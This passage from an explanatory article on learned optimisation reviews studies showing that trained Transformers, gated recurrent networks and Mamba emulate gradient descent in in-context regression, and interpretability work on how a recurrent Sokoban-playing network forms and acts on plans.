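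The resulting optimiser can be bad. With normally distributed starting values, its predictions are on average only a fifth of the correct value, however long the sequence, because training has to set one step size for all sequences. If the starting values have a variance of 1 and the sequences are long, the layer multiplies the correct answer for each coordinate by 0.2m², where m is that coordinate's magnitude. It returns 20% of the correct value when m is 1, 80% when m is 2 and 180% when m is 3. The layer does recover the rule if each sequence has just one non-zero coordinate and its magnitude is always the same, because one step size then suits every case.

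Zheng and colleagues also considered sequences that always start with a list of ones. They proved that training then does not lead to plain gradient descent on the squared error, unless some of the weights are frozen. In simulations, the trained layer seemed to run a version of gradient descent that rescales and mixes the directions. So a change in the data was enough to change the algorithm in a one-layer model with a linear task. This is a good reason not to assume that a large language model runs gradient descent because a small Transformer does.

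### The same step in recurrent networks

Linear attention can be written as a recurrent network. The network can keep a running total of the products xy in its state and multiply that total by each new input, so it doesn't have to go back over all the examples. This requires multiplying numbers from the input together, which gates do.

Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, trained gated linear recurrent networks on regression problems with 12 examples each. The trained networks reached an average loss of 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for the best possible single gradient step. These networks only add and multiply, so each one computes a polynomial, which the group compared with gradient descent term by term. The coefficients that should matter were about 0.068 in the networks and 0.0676 in the gradient step, and the others were close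 to zero.

In a related experiment, a network with 100 units learned to imitate a linear attention layer, and the group could then delete 86 of the units without changing what the network computed. Of the remaining 14, ten stored running totals through loops with a weight of 1, and four held only the current input. Training alone produced these loops, which provide the perfect storage that fixed-weight learners need.

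A single LSTM layer can in principle reproduce linear attention, but the trained LSTMs did not. They did about as well as GRUs, which Zucchet and colleagues show cannot reproduce it. On the regression problems, however, GRUs did best of all the designs, and non-linear networks with enough weights beat the single gradient step. These networks must be using a better algorithm, but the study does not establish what it is.

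There is also a theorem for Mamba, a state-space model whose gates depend on the input. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, proved that gradient descent from random starting weights leads a one-layer Mamba to the following rule, with high probability:

m(t+1) = α m(t) + (1 − α) β y x

Here m is the network's estimate of w, which it can read from its state, and α and β are constants. With N examples, α is 2^(−1/N), so the oldest example counts about half as much as the newest. The researchers fixed this rate of forgetting and some other parts of the network in advance, and trained only the rest. The theorem also requires a large state and a small step size in training.

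Jiang and colleagues describe the rule as a variant of online gradient descent, which takes one example at a time. Each update is a gradient step towards βyx, so the rule keeps a weighted average of the products yx. It doesn't correct the prediction error, as the fixed-weight learner described earlier does, and this makes it less accurate. With five inputs and no noise, five examples are enough to calculate w exactly. After 100 examples, the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 0.45, compared with 2.5 for a network that always answers 0.

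A network's design can make a gradient step easier to find through training. In *Learning in the Recurrent State*, Tian, Sushma and colleagues (2024) gave a linear recurrent network a window of three consecutive items, so that it processes an input, its answer and the next input together. They also built in the multiplications that a gradient step needs. If each item has ten numbers, their design has on the order of 100 weights to learn, compared with 10,000 in a generic gated network. After training on artificial problems, the weights agreed with those the group had calculated by hand. The design left little to be learned, but the result supports the idea that whether training can reach such a solution depends heavily on architecture.

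Most of these recurrent networks trained on regression problems, each with a new rule, so they are closer to meta-trained learners than to networks that come to optimise as a by-product. The Transformers that predicted sequences are a better example of optimisation arising as a by-product, and a game-playing agent is an even better one.

### Plans in a Sokoban-playing network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around walls onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), to play the game. The DRC has no built-in game model or search. In the version that later researchers studied most, three LSTM layers run three times before each move. Each layer's state has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for every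 square.

Guez and colleagues noticed that the network solved more levels if they made it wait at the start. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy and found that six extra thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. Levels with longer solutions benefited more. In the levels it solved only with the extra steps, the network would otherwise have pushed its first box about four steps too early. It also seemed to have learned to wait on its own, because it sometimes walked in circles before making a move that it could not undo.

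Benefiting from extra time is consistent with planning, but it doesn't show how the network uses that time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the network's state. They trained a simple readout to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. A second readout predicted the agent's path. Both worked much better than readouts trained on the picture of the board, so the readouts were not solving the puzzles themselves. When the network had to wait five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate with almost every update.

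They then changed the agent's plans in levels designed with a short and a long route. They added numbers to the state that, according to the readouts, meant "never step here" on the short route and "go this way" at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random numbers of similar size.

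| Layer changed | Agent's route, readout's numbers | Agent's route, random numbers | Box's route, readout's numbers | Box's route, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The decoded plans therefore affect what the agent does. On harder, standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) redirected a box in about half of their attempts. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted success in any of the three alternative directions, since interventions tended to fail if they would have got the box stuck. When the interventions stopped, the network usually returned to a better plan.

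#### How the network builds a plan

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of the planning algorithm in the weights. The network's state consists of 96 grids of numbers, and 59 of them store parts of a plan. In some of these, a high number on a square means that a box there will move right. When the researchers erased what the 59 grids carried over from one step to the next, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 grids lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen plan grids lowered it by 41.3%.

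The network starts a path at each box and another at each target. Small sets of weights then extend the paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These weights contain part of a model of the game, because they encode the fact that a box moved right ends up one square to the right. The weights that turn a path are smaller, so paths tend to continue straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend paths also carry these numbers back along a blocked path, erasing its last few squares so that another route can form. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

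If the path-extending weights build the plans, strengthening them should help the network find longer routes. The group tested this by multiplying these weights by 1.4, and the network, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, solved a 40 by 40 level. They also found the same kinds of grids and weights in four other networks trained from different random starting points. The account is incomplete, since about a fifth of the grids still have no clear interpretation, but it describes a causal mechanism and not only a set of readable numbers.

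#### Is it an optimiser?

The answer depends on the definition of planning or search. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. They consider the Sokoban agent to meet this definition, and compare its method to a search that works from both ends at once and follows many paths in parallel. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used a stricter standard for search, which required the network to generate several plans, predict how good each one is and choose the best. They found a plan but no sign that the network scored whole plans against each other, although they had low confidence in this negative result. A year later they described competition between paths, which is at least a rough form of selection.

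The algorithm is also fairly specialised. It relies on a board where each move affects only neighbouring squares, and on a state laid out like that board. It still works with extra boxes and targets and with walls that appear in the middle of a level, so it is much more than a table of solutions. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a similar agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, and both groups found plans in a Sokoban network without recurrence. We don't yet know whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an environment without a grid-like layout.

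Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and this requirement has the least evidence. Training rewarded the agent for placing boxes and finishing levels and penalised it slightly for every step. Inside the network, researchers have found representations of the targets' locations, and rules for connecting boxes to targets. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a readout to find the value of a plan, but it did not succeed. The objective may be implicit in the rules. If so, there is no separate objective to read off, and predicting the network's behaviour on an unfamiliar kind of level requires working out what the rules would do there.
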